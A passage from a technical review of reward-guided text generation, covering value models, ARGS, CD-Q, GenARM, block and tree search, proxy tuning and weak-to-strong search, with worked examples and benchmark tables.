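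Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, propose scoring a prefix by the reward of its best possible ending, which is more optimistic than V_soft. They object that V_avg depends on the generator, the model that guidance is meant to improve. In their example, one prefix leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. V_avg is 0 for the first prefix and 4 for the second, although only the first can reach the best response. Scoring by the best ending gives 6 for the first and 4 for the second. V_soft is higher for the first prefix if λ is above about 0.34 and higher for the second if λ is below that.

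Their objection is reasonable if the only aim is to find the single best response. But if departing from the generator is penalized, the value ought to depend on how probable the good endings are. A score based only on the best possible ending treats a one-in-a-million continuation like a likely one. It may also be uninformative early in a response, since almost any opening can still lead to an excellent ending.

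### Value models and process reward models

Researchers working on mathematical reasoning often guide unfinished answers with a process reward model, which evaluates whether the steps written so far are correct. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) describes this evaluation as backward-looking and contrasts it with a value model, which estimates whether the unfinished answer will lead to a correct final answer.

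In the Game of 24, one of their two test tasks, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A step can be correct and still make 24 unreachable. With 4, 4, 10 and 10, the step "10 + 10 = 20" is correct, but it leaves 4, 4 and 20, which cannot make 24. A process reward model that checks only correctness would pass this step, while an accurate value model would score it 0. The step "10 × 10 = 100" is also correct, and it leads to (100 − 4) / 4 = 24.

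Conversely, the chance of a correct final answer can still be high after a wrong step, if the generator would normally correct the mistake two lines later.

Yu and colleagues trained a value model by labelling every prefix of a sampled solution with the correctness of that solution's final answer. For each prefix, the best possible prediction is the share of solutions continuing from it that turn out right, which is V_avg for a pass-or-fail reward. Guided by this model, a 7-billion-parameter generator solved 78.7% of the Game of 24 puzzles while considering 20 candidates per step. It solved 11% with greedy decoding and 11.7% with majority voting over 100 attempts. Neither baseline used a guide, so these results show that looking ahead helps, but not whether a value model works better than a process reward model.

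The difference between a process reward model and a value model depends partly on what the training labels measure. Yu and colleagues accept that annotators could mark whether each step is both correct and helpful, which would bring a process reward model closer to a value model but would take a lot of labour. They also cite evidence that step-by-step labels work better for checking complete solutions. The names don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of model, since Rohatgi and colleagues use "process verifier" for any model that assesses partial responses, including value models.

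### ARGS: a reward model applied to prefixes

The cheapest option is to train no value model at all and hand the unfinished text to an ordinary reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do exactly this. At each position, their program takes the generator's k most probable tokens, appends each to the prefix in turn, and computes

score(z) = log π0(z | s) + w · r(sz)

It then picks the token with the highest score or samples one with probabilities based on the scores. On the logarithmic scale, this is the exact next-token rule with w in place of λ and r(sz) in place of V_soft(sz).

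Khanov and colleagues tested the method on a LLaMA generator with 7 billion parameters, using w = 1.5, k = 10, and responses of at most 128 tokens. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, but the same reward model both steered the text and measured the gain. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 rated the guided response as better or equal 64.33% of the time. Raising w helped up to a point, after which even the measured reward fell. They suspected that a high weight favours short-term rewards over the coherence of the whole response.

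The underlying problem is that this reward model had learned only from comparisons of complete responses, which don't constrain its scores for prefixes. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such training is compatible with any prefix scores. In the extreme case, a reward model could give 0 to every prefix and still fit the training data perfectly, as long as it scored complete responses correctly. ARGS would then choose every token except the last without any guidance from the reward model.

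The proof shows what is possible, but a trained network is unlikely to behave that extremely. It will probably apply some of what it has learned and score a prefix as if it were the complete response, which still ignores what the generator would add next.

Rashid also compared the scores with the judgments of two volunteers, who looked at pairs of summaries, some of them cut short, and picked the more promising one. A reward model for complete summaries agreed with the volunteers on 80% of the uncut pairs. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the full length, agreement was 50%, 43% and 50%, no better than chance. There were only about ten pairs at each length, so the exact percentages mean little, but the drop is in the direction expected from the argument.

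In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) exposed the weakness on longer responses when they tried ARGS on AlpacaEval 2, where answers can run well past 128 tokens. They found that w = 1.5 produced gibberish, so they cut the weight to 0.4, the largest value they found that avoided it. Even at 0.4, they report that ARGS struggled with long responses and often drifted into gibberish as the text went on.

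The weight w strongly affects how easily the reward model can override the generator. Suppose the generator gives a sensible token a probability of 0.6 and an odd one 0.01, so their log probabilities differ by 4.1. With w = 1.5, the odd token ranks higher if the reward model scores it more than 2.7 points above the sensible one. With w = 0.4, it needs a lead of 10.2. If prefix scores are noisy, leads of 2.7 may occur occasionally, and a longer response has more steps at which they could. Each odd token chosen this way becomes part of the prefix for every later choice.

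Xu and colleagues attribute the breakdown to inaccurate scores for partial responses. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture, and they were testing ARGS as a rival to their own method. They did not test a value model that scores partial responses accurately at the same weight, which would have shown whether the cause was inaccurate scores or excessive guidance. Later users have kept the weight lower. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, from June 2026, still includes ARGS as a baseline but sets w to 0.5 or 1.0.

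On short texts, ARGS can outperform Controlled Decoding, even though only Controlled Decoding has a well-defined target. In Rashid's tests on Reddit summaries, a separate reward model gave unguided text an average score of −0.11, Controlled Decoding 0.32 and ARGS 1.57. Text guided by a reward model that had also trained on prefixes averaged 2.36. On two other datasets, Controlled Decoding and ARGS scored too close together to distinguish with 100 samples. Controlled Decoding's low score on the summaries probably reflects how well its value model had learned its target.

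## Training a value model and applying it by token or by block

A value model needs training data that pairs unfinished responses with final rewards, and the generator can supply most of it. The generator writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and each response is cut after every token to make partial responses with the same reward. A 100-token response with a reward of 1.5 yields 100 training examples, all labelled 1.5.

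### Regression on the final reward

Yang and Klein labelled prefixes this way in 2021, for attributes that a finished text either has or lacks. For numerical rewards, Mudgal and colleagues use squared error:

loss = ½ · Σ_t [V(s_t) − r(y)]²

Here s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response y. The labels are noisy because each depends on a single sampled ending. Suppose "Could you please" leads to a reward of 2 in three samples out of ten and to 0 in the other seven. Predicting the average, 0.6, gives the lowest squared error, so regression trains the value model to predict V_avg.

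Training on the noisy labels works only if the generator wrote the responses. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under that condition and some technical assumptions, the training converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values. If people wrote the notes, the value model would learn from how people continue after "Could you please", which may differ from how the generator continues.

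Yang and Klein's poetry test shows how this training can help a model plan ahead. GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to add a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. Three small predictors, trained on samples from the generator, estimated whether the finished line would meet each requirement. The guided model succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version and 0% for the unguided model. In one case, it had to rhyme with "fear" and had three syllables left. It could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth and final syllable. With the constraints, an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

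### Bootstrapping from the next token

The value of a prefix is also the average value of the prefixes one token longer:

V_avg(s) = Σ_z π0(z | s) · V_avg(sz)

CD-Q, the training method that Mudgal and colleagues propose, uses this identity to replace most of the noisy labels. The loss is ½ · Σ_t [V(s_t) − v_t]², where v_t is the reward if the response is complete and otherwise

v_t = Σ_z π0(z | s_t) · V(s_t z)

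Suppose the generator gives "stop", "try" and "keep" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value model currently predicts values of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8 for the prefix followed by each token. The target for the prefix is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.56, whichever token came next in the sample. Training treats this target as a fixed number and adjusts only the prediction for the shorter prefix.

Because the sum includes the generator's probabilities, the responses can come from an existing dataset. However, the targets are only as good as the value model's current predictions, which are poor early in training. Information about the reward also has to travel back from the end of the response one token at a time.

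Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, mix the two kinds of label. They use a standard reinforcement learning method in which a weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture:

target_t = (1 − α) · V(s_t+1) + α · target_t+1

The last target is the reward itself. With α = 1, the value model is trained to predict the final reward from every prefix, and with α = 0, the label for each earlier prefix is just the model's prediction for the next one. Han and colleagues mostly used α = 0.95, which gives the reward about half the weight in the label of a prefix 14 tokens before the end, but only 8% at 50 tokens before the end. Setting α to 0 made the results slightly worse.

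Han and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. When they tripled the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the value model's error fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the average reward of the guided text rose from 0.29 to 0.41. They measured the error against the average reward of ten completions per prefix.

### Reusing the critic from reinforcement learning

Developers who use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, already train a value model alongside the language model. This second network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come after a prefix, and PPO uses its predictions to decide which tokens to make more probable. Developers usually discard the critic after training, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) keeps it to guide decoding.

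Leaving out a discount for distant rewards, the critic minimises [V(s_t) − G_t]², where

G_t = r(y) − β · Σ_i log[π(y_i | s_i−1) / π0(y_i | s_i−1)]

The sum runs over the tokens still to be written. π is the model in training, and π0 is its starting point. At the start of training, the two models are identical and the penalties are zero, so the average of G_t is V_avg. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, the average would be V_soft for λ = 1/β. A real critic falls short of that by an amount that depends on the training run.

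The critic also belongs to the retrained model, so the generator in these experiments was the PPO-tuned model, kept frozen. The results therefore measure the effect of adding guidance to a model already trained with PPO.

### A reward made of token probabilities

*GenARM* avoids separate value training by choosing a reward model that splits into one score per token. Xu and colleagues call it an autoregressive reward model. It is an ordinary language model, π_r, and its score for a response is the logarithm of the probability it gives that response:

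r(y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | s_t−1)

The training data are the usual comparisons between a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form,

loss = −log σ(β_r · [log π_r(y_w) − log π_r(y_l)])

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β_r is a constant. During generation, the next-token rule is

π(z | s) ∝ π0(z | s) · π_r(z | s)^λ

One run of the guide gives scores for the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary value model has to score each candidate token separately.

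Xu and colleagues prove that any reward for complete responses can be written as a log probability without changing preferences between responses to the same prompt. The conversion exponentiates the reward, divides by the sum of the exponentiated rewards over all responses, and takes the log, which subtracts the same constant from the reward of every response to that prompt.

However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the scores for individual tokens are correct. In the earlier example, token a always earns 1, and token b earns 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Exponentiating the rewards 1, 4 and 0 gives 2.7, 54.6 and 1.0, so π_r gives b a probability of 55.6/58.3, or 0.95. The two tokens are equally likely under the generator, so with λ = 1 the guided probability of b is also 0.95. The exact rule gives 0.81. The guided probability is higher because π_r counts the ending worth 4 in full,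 although the generator writes it only one time in five after b. Some other π_r would produce the exact probabilities at each step, but the loss compares only complete responses and has no term that favours it.

An untrained guide of this kind also changes the generator's probabilities. Xu and colleagues started π_r as a copy of the generator in their main 7-billion-parameter test. With λ = 1, such a copy squares every probability before rescaling, which raises "stop" from 0.50 to 0.66. Part of any gain could therefore come from making the generator favour its most likely tokens more strongly. A related method compares a small model after preference training with the same model before it, scoring tokens by log[π_tuned(z | s) / π_untuned(z | s)]. This score is zero when training starts because the two versions are identical.

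### Adding scores to single tokens

A program can apply any of these guides by adding λ times the score to the generator's logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities. An ordinary value model would need tens of thousands of evaluations to score the full vocabulary, so programs score only the most probable tokens, as ARGS does. Yang and Klein scored the top 200, and Han and colleagues scored the top 20 in their summary comparisons.

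The remaining tokens need a score as well. If they stay at zero while the 20 scored tokens have values around 3, then with λ = 1 each scored token becomes about 20 times more likely relative to the unscored ones. If the values are around −3, the unscored tokens gain that advantage instead. Han and colleagues give every unscored token the average value of the scored ones. Removing this correction made their results considerably worse.

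They also tried to score the whole vocabulary at once with a network that had 32,000 outputs, one per token. Rare tokens seldom appeared in its training data, so their outputs could be arbitrary. Several fixes helped, but the network still didn't perform as well as the simpler value model.

Token guidance needs only the generator's top probabilities, so it can work through a commercial interface. Han and colleagues guided GPT-3.5 this way on a task that required correct calls to a home-search tool. OpenAI's interface returned the five most likely tokens at each step, and a 1-billion-parameter value model rescored them. With one worked example in the prompt, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5%.

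A developer can also add the scores of several guides. For V_avg this is exact, because the average of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their averages. For V_soft it is generally only an approximation. Mudgal and colleagues found that a guide for helpful and harmless answers also made the answers longer, so they added the score of a second guide that penalized length. This returned answers to their usual length but lost some of the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness. They could change the balance between the two guides without retraining.

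### Choosing among blocks

Block decoding has two settings, the number of alternative blocks at each step (K) and the length of each block in tokens (M). M sets how often the guide chooses between alternatives. If M is 1, the guide chooses among K sampled tokens at every position. If M is the length of the whole response, the guide chooses once among K complete responses, which is best-of-K.

Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence by multiplying the formula for best-of-K by the number of blocks. For a response of 128 tokens and K = 4, the bound grows quickly as the blocks get shorter:

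| Block length M | Choices by the guide | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (best-of-4) | 1 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 4 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 16 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 128 | 81.4 |

The last figure greatly overstates the real divergence, because four draws of a single token are often the same. If one token has a probability of 0.95, all four draws produce it 81% of the time, leaving the guide only one candidate.

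Selecting by block can save samples because no single draw has to be good throughout. Suppose a response has three parts, the generator writes each part well with independent probability 0.2, and the guide recognises good parts. All three parts of a complete draw are good with probability 0.008, so best-of-50 finds a fully good response 33% of the time. With K = 6 candidates per part, each part has a 74% chance of having at least one good candidate, and all three do 40% of the time.

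In experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, block decoding with K = 6 reached nearly the same reward and KL divergence as best-of-50. They describe this as using up to ten times fewer samples. The reward was response length, which they chose because a length count has no noise and no errors to exploit. The CD-Q value model did well in this test, but the regression model made noisier predictions and fell behind when used to choose blocks.

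The results were less favourable with learned rewards. On helpful and harmless dialogue, judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, block decoding clearly beat token guidance but did not match best-of-K. It also fell short of best-of-K on summaries. One likely reason is that best-of-K can apply the reward model to finished responses, so it doesn't have to predict how they will turn out. Given pairs of complete dialogue responses, the reward model picked the preferred one 71% of the time and the value models 63%. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and the largest blocks tested had 32 tokens.

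Block decoding commits to one continuation after each choice, so a single misjudgement can discard the best response. Chunk-level beam search instead keeps W unfinished responses, extends each with K new blocks, scores all W · K results and keeps the best W. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used this search to compare a regression-trained value model with the log-ratio score from the tuned and untuned versions of a small model. The value model was better at ranking blocks, and the log ratio was better at adjusting tokens. The paper's combined method therefore uses the log ratio to sample each token and the value model to rank the blocks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length, from 19.5% to 26.5%.

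One token usually changes the expected reward only a little, so even a small prediction error can make the value model rank two tokens in the wrong order. Two blocks of 30 tokens are likely to differ more in expected reward, so an error of the same size is less likely to change their ranking.

### Tree search

Tree search looks further ahead before choosing a token. Liu, Cohen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo made famous. Each simulation starts at the current prefix and follows promising tokens until it reaches a prefix it has not yet examined. The program adds the generator's likeliest next tokens as branches there, asks the critic for the value of the new prefix, and updates the averages along the path back to the start. At each branching point it follows the token z with the highest

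Q(s, z) + c · π(z | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(sz))

Q is the estimated value of the branch, N counts visits, and the constant c sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely visited. Suppose N(s) = 9 and c = 1. "Stop" has Q = 0.2, probability 0.5 and five visits, so its total is 0.2 + 0.5 · 3/6 = 0.45. "Try" has Q = 0.6, probability 0.3 and two visits, for a total of 0.90. "Keep" has Q = 0.4, probability 0.2 and one visit, for a total of 0.70. The next simulation follows "try" because it has the highest total. In the main setting, the program runs 50 simulations, selects the next token according to the visit counts, then searches again from the longer prefix.

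To adapt the standard algorithm to language models, Liu, Cohen and colleagues start the Q of each unvisited branch at the value of the prefix above it instead of at zero. The PPO values could be in the tens, so if unvisited branches started at zero, the first branch with a large positive value would receive nearly all later visits.

The largest gains came when the model had to continue negative openings positively and positive openings negatively. Success rose from 52% to 87% for positive continuations and from 65% to 91% for negative ones. Best-of-50 hardly changed either rate, but it also used the critic to choose among samples, so this is weak evidence about best-of-n with a good reward model. Human judges agreed that the search produced the desired sentiment more often, but they found the text generated without search more relevant to the opening, by 44% to 37% for positive targets and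 50% to 30% for negative ones. On dialogue, the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate with human judges was 5 percentage points higher.

The tree's contribution is harder to judge. Without the tree, the dialogue reward fell to 0.89, well below that of the unguided model. But that version sampled among the generator's top tokens using only the critic's values, without the generator's probabilities. The usual token rule keeps those probabilities and might have done much better.

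### Comparisons with guides and generators of equal size

Xu and colleagues provide the cleanest early comparison. They used a LLaMA generator and guides, each with 7 billion parameters, and 300 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Responses had at most 128 tokens, and GPT-4 judged them in pairs. The trained baseline was the same generator after one epoch of DPO on the same dataset.

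Two competing methods, Transfer-Q and CARDS, used a reward model for complete responses in more elaborate ways than ARGS. Transfer-Q samples ten candidate tokens, generates 20 more tokens after each and scores the results. CARDS generates short segments of text and selects among them with the reward model.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
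| Transfer-Q against DPO | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS against DPO | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |

GenARM's lead of 2.9 percentage points over DPO is about nine prompts out of 300. The standard error of such a difference is about 5.6 points, so this test shows no clear difference between the two methods. The leads over ARGS and Transfer-Q are far too large to be chance, and they support the argument that a guide needs training on partial responses or a score that splits by token. However, the comparison included no trained value model, so it doesn't show that GenARM's format is better than regression or bootstrapping. Xu and colleagues also used 7-billion-parameter guides with larger generators, which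 raises the separate question of what a weaker guide can judge.

Han and colleagues did test a value model of the same size as its generator, again with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and GPT-4 as judge. It beat DPO in 55% of dialogue comparisons. On summaries, it won 60% of comparisons against PPO and 49% against best-of-128, practically a tie, averaged over three kinds of summary quality. Their PPO baseline was unstable on dialogue even after more than 20 tuning attempts, so a better-tuned PPO run might have performed better.

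These results all date from 2024 or earlier, and they come from models that were small even then and gave short answers. They show that steering with a separate value model can work as well as preference training under matched conditions, but they don't show how it would compare with the training methods or generators of 2026.

### When guidance leaves the training data

When a value model is trained on unguided samples, using it to guide the generator shifts the text it scores away from its training data. Suppose guidance has the effect of keeping only the best 1 in 245 of the generator's responses, which is a KL divergence of 5.5 nats. If the value model was trained on 10,000 unguided responses, only about 41 of them resemble the text it scores during guided decoding.

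*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, calls this a distributional gap and addresses it with iterative value refinement. The generator first writes four responses per prompt, and the value model is trained by regression on their rewards. The generator then writes new responses guided by the value model, which is trained again on those. Most experiments used two rounds.

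Retraining changes what the value model learns to predict, as well as the examples it sees. In the example with tokens a and b, the model learns V_avg in the first round, which is 0.8 for b. Under guidance with λ = 1, however, responses that begin with b earn an average reward of 3.73. If the model learns this value in the second round and the program applies it to the original generator, b's probability rises from 0.45 to 0.94. The exact rule gives 0.81. The second round overshoots because it counts the reward that later guidance will bring but not the KL divergence that guidance will add. Reward minus KL still improves from 1.65 in the first round to 1.91 in the second, and the maximum is 1.98.

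Liu, Li and colleagues tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter guide, a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator for summaries and an 8-billion-parameter one for dialogue. These are the average rewards with chunk-level beam search:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Regression (FUDGE) | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Four samples per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
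| Four samples per prompt, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round helped dialogue much more than summaries, where most of the gain had come earlier. Extra data alone probably doesn't explain the dialogue result, because using five unguided samples per prompt instead of four helped only slightly, while the round of guided samples raised the reward by 0.3. A third round added little, bringing the reward to 3.15.

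The behaviour under stronger token guidance also fits the diagnosis. On summaries, the rewards of the older methods declined once the KL divergence passed 0.4, while the refined guide reached a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8. The same reward model supplied the training labels and the final scores, so the decline came from the older guides failing to predict those scores and can't be explained by the reward model's errors.

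Because of that shared reward model, the reward table also can't show whether people would prefer the text. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the dialogue responses with the unguided generator's. The refined guide won 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a version of DPO that trained on fresh samples, 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 64.9% for regression. By the paper's estimate, the two rounds took eight times as much training computation as the simpler value models and half as much as DPO.

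In a smaller test, Liu, Li and colleagues used prompts meant to trick a model into harmful answers. They trained one value model on responses from a safety-tuned Llama 3 model and another on responses from an uncensored version, then used each value model to steer both language models. The uncensored model's share of safe answers rose from 65% to 81% with the value model trained on safety-tuned responses, and to 86% with the one trained on uncensored responses. The value model trained on uncensored responses also did slightly better at steering the safety-tuned model, with 97.5% safe answers compared with 96.1%. They suggest that the uncensored model's more varied responses made better training data. The test used 200 prompts, so the difference for the safety-tuned model is about three answers, and only the result for the uncensored model gives that explanation much support.

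## When the guide is weaker than the generator

Guided decoding is most attractive when the guide is small, because a developer can then train a model with a few billion parameters to steer one ten times as large. Such a guide can be weaker than its generator in that it has fewer parameters, writes worse text, is worse at telling good responses from bad ones, or has learned from less data. Only misjudging the candidates the generator actually produces does direct harm. The other weaknesses matter only when they lead to such misjudgements, which they often don't.

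### Why judgement matters most

Parameter count poorly predicts how well a model judges. Krause and colleagues' guide controlled the tone of a generator more than four times its size. But when Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 check maths solutions by Qwen3-32B, a newer model less than half its size, Qwen2.5 rejected only 17% of the wrong ones.

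A guide's writing ability matters less than one might expect, because a guide normally judges text instead of writing it. A small model that can't write a tactful note may still recognise that "learn some basic manners" is rude. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception called Nudging, in which a small aligned model supplies its own tokens wherever the large model is uncertain. Any clumsy wording from the small model therefore ends up in the answer.

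The guide's training set can also be small, as long as it covers the kinds of text the generator writes. A few thousand labelled notes may be enough to train a politeness guide, even though the generator learned from trillions of tokens.

Suppose the generator writes two proofs of an inequality, one correct but awkward and the other elegant but flawed. The flawed proof divides both sides by a quantity that may be negative, without reversing the inequality in that case. A small guide that has learned what good proofs usually look like may still score the elegant proof higher. Best-of-n would then return the flawed proof, whereas picking at random would return the correct one half the time.

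How good does the judgement have to be? Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the guide accepts a correct response with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. If the program draws responses until the guide accepts one, the chance that the accepted response is correct is

p · a / [p · a + (1 − p) · b]

The accepted responses are correct more often than the generator's accuracy, p, whenever the guide accepts correct responses at a higher rate, a, than incorrect ones, b. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time and the guide judges both correct and incorrect responses with 65% accuracy, so that a = 0.65 and b = 0.35. The accepted responses are then correct 88% of the time. The guide can therefore be much less accurate than the generator and still improve its output.

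The calculation assumes that the generator's answers to a given problem vary and that the guide's errors are independent from one answer to the next. If the generator gives the same wrong answer every time on a fifth of the problems, no guide can select a better one for those problems. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between the formula above and p the "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 pairs of models, letting each generator try each problem up to ten times. The predicted gains correlated with the real ones, more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

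Many guides give graded scores instead of verdicts. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) separates two qualities of such scores. A guide is calibrated if, among responses it scores at 0.8, about 80% are correct. It is sharp if most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. A guide that gives every response 0.8 is calibrated for a generator with 80% accuracy, but it is useless for choosing among candidates. A guide that is sharp but not calibrated can be worse than no guide, because it can score wrong candidates close to 1.

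### The log-ratio guide

A developer who wants a small guide doesn't always need to train one. Many open models are available both before and after preference training, so the log ratio mentioned earlier is ready to use. For a complete response, it is

score(y) = log π_tuned(y | x) − log π_untuned(y | x)

The score is positive if tuning made the response more likely and negative if tuning made it less likely. The subtraction cancels much of the small model's error as a generator. For example, if both the tuned and untuned versions give a fine but unusual phrase a probability ten times too low, that error doesn't affect the score.

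The score also works for unfinished responses. Rearranging the earlier formula for π*(s), the probability that a response from the reweighted distribution begins with s, gives

log[π*(s) / π0(s)] = λ · V_soft(s) − log Z

If the tuned model optimally trades off reward against KL divergence from the untuned model, then the log ratio for a prefix is λ times the prefix's value, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to score partial responses without training a value model.

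This V_soft describes the endings that the small model would write, so it can undervalue an opening that only a stronger model would finish well. In the earlier example with λ = 1, token a always led to a reward of 1, and token b led to a reward of 4 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If the small model would find the good ending after b only 2% of the time, its V_soft for b is log(0.02 · e⁴ + 0.98) = 0.73, which is lower than the value of 1 for a. Guided by these values, the generator picks b with probability 0.43, while the exact rule gives 0.81.

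### Proxy tuning

The log ratio can adjust individual tokens. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, add the difference between the small models' logits to those of the generator:

logit(z) = logit_generator(z) + logit_tuned(z) − logit_untuned(z)

The method multiplies the generator's probability for each token z by π_tuned(z | s) / π_untuned(z | s), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the generator gives "stop", "try" and "keep" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The small model gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 before tuning and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 after it, so the ratios are 0.5, 2 and 1.5. The products are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.30, which rescale to 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26.

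Liu, Han and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter guides for Llama 2 generators with 13 and 70 billion parameters. For general instruction following, the guide was the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model, minus its untuned version. For programming, it was a version with further training on Python code. These are the results for the larger generator, in per cent:

| Test | Tuned 7B model alone | 70B unguided | 70B guided | 70B tuned directly |
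|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions, open answers) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| CodexEval (Python functions) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (Python problems) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Across the instruction-following tests, guidance closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its directly tuned version. It closed 97% of the gap on open-ended instructions but only 53% on school maths. The untuned model scored just 3.7% on AlpacaFarm, which shows how little it behaved like an assistant, so much of the improvement there came from answering the question at all.

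On the coding benchmark DS-1000, the guided 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the small tuned model that guided it did alone. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale adds little once a small model has specialised in a domain.

Another experiment used a 7-billion-parameter guide tuned specifically on GSM8K, where the reference solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. With this guide, the large generator used that format in more than 99.7% of its responses. The mathematical skill transferred only in part. The generator's accuracy rose to 53.9%, above the guide's own 40.6% but below the 67.9% of a directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model.

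Adding logits requires all three models to share one vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove this restriction by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. Every text is a sequence of bytes, so all models can share this vocabulary of 256 values. Their program computes a byte's probability by adding up the probabilities of all valid token sequences that match the text so far and continue with that byte.

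In one experiment, the tuned and untuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 steered Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned model. The tuned small model solved 51.9% of GSM8K math problems by itself, and the unguided generator solved 55.3%. With guidance, the generator solved 76.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the tuned small model scored 35.2%, the unguided generator 27.8% and the guided generator 59.5%.

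These results show that a weaker guide can improve accuracy, not only style. The guide was worse at the maths than the generator but still raised the generator's accuracy by 21 points, probably by steering it to reason step by step and give a clear final answer. The generator's unguided MMLU score was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the score greatly understated what it had learned. A small model can detect whether the next token continues a step-by-step solution even if it would often get the arithmetic wrong.

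### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues apply the log ratio to chunks of text instead of single tokens. They use the chunk-level beam search described earlier, in which the generator extends several unfinished responses and the guide keeps the best. The generator writes each chunk without guidance, and the small models score the result as plain text. The models therefore don't need a common vocabulary, and the method also works with a generator available only through a commercial API.

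The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers that the models had to beat and also judged the comparisons, with a correction for answer length. The guides were two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each paired with its version before preference training. By themselves, they won 13.2% and 9.5% of comparisons. The table gives the win rates of the generators they steered, in per cent:

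| Generator | Unguided | Best-of-n, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-n, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

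Best-of-n used the same log ratio to choose among complete responses. It drew as many samples as the search considered blocks at each step, which was 16 for the two smallest generators and four for the others. The search beat best-of-n in all ten pairings, which is unlikely to be chance, but some of the differences are small. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gain from 36.6% to 37.9% could easily be noise.

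Tulu won fewer comparisons than Zephyr when it generated the answers itself, but as a guide it improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the strongest generator, slightly more than Zephyr did.

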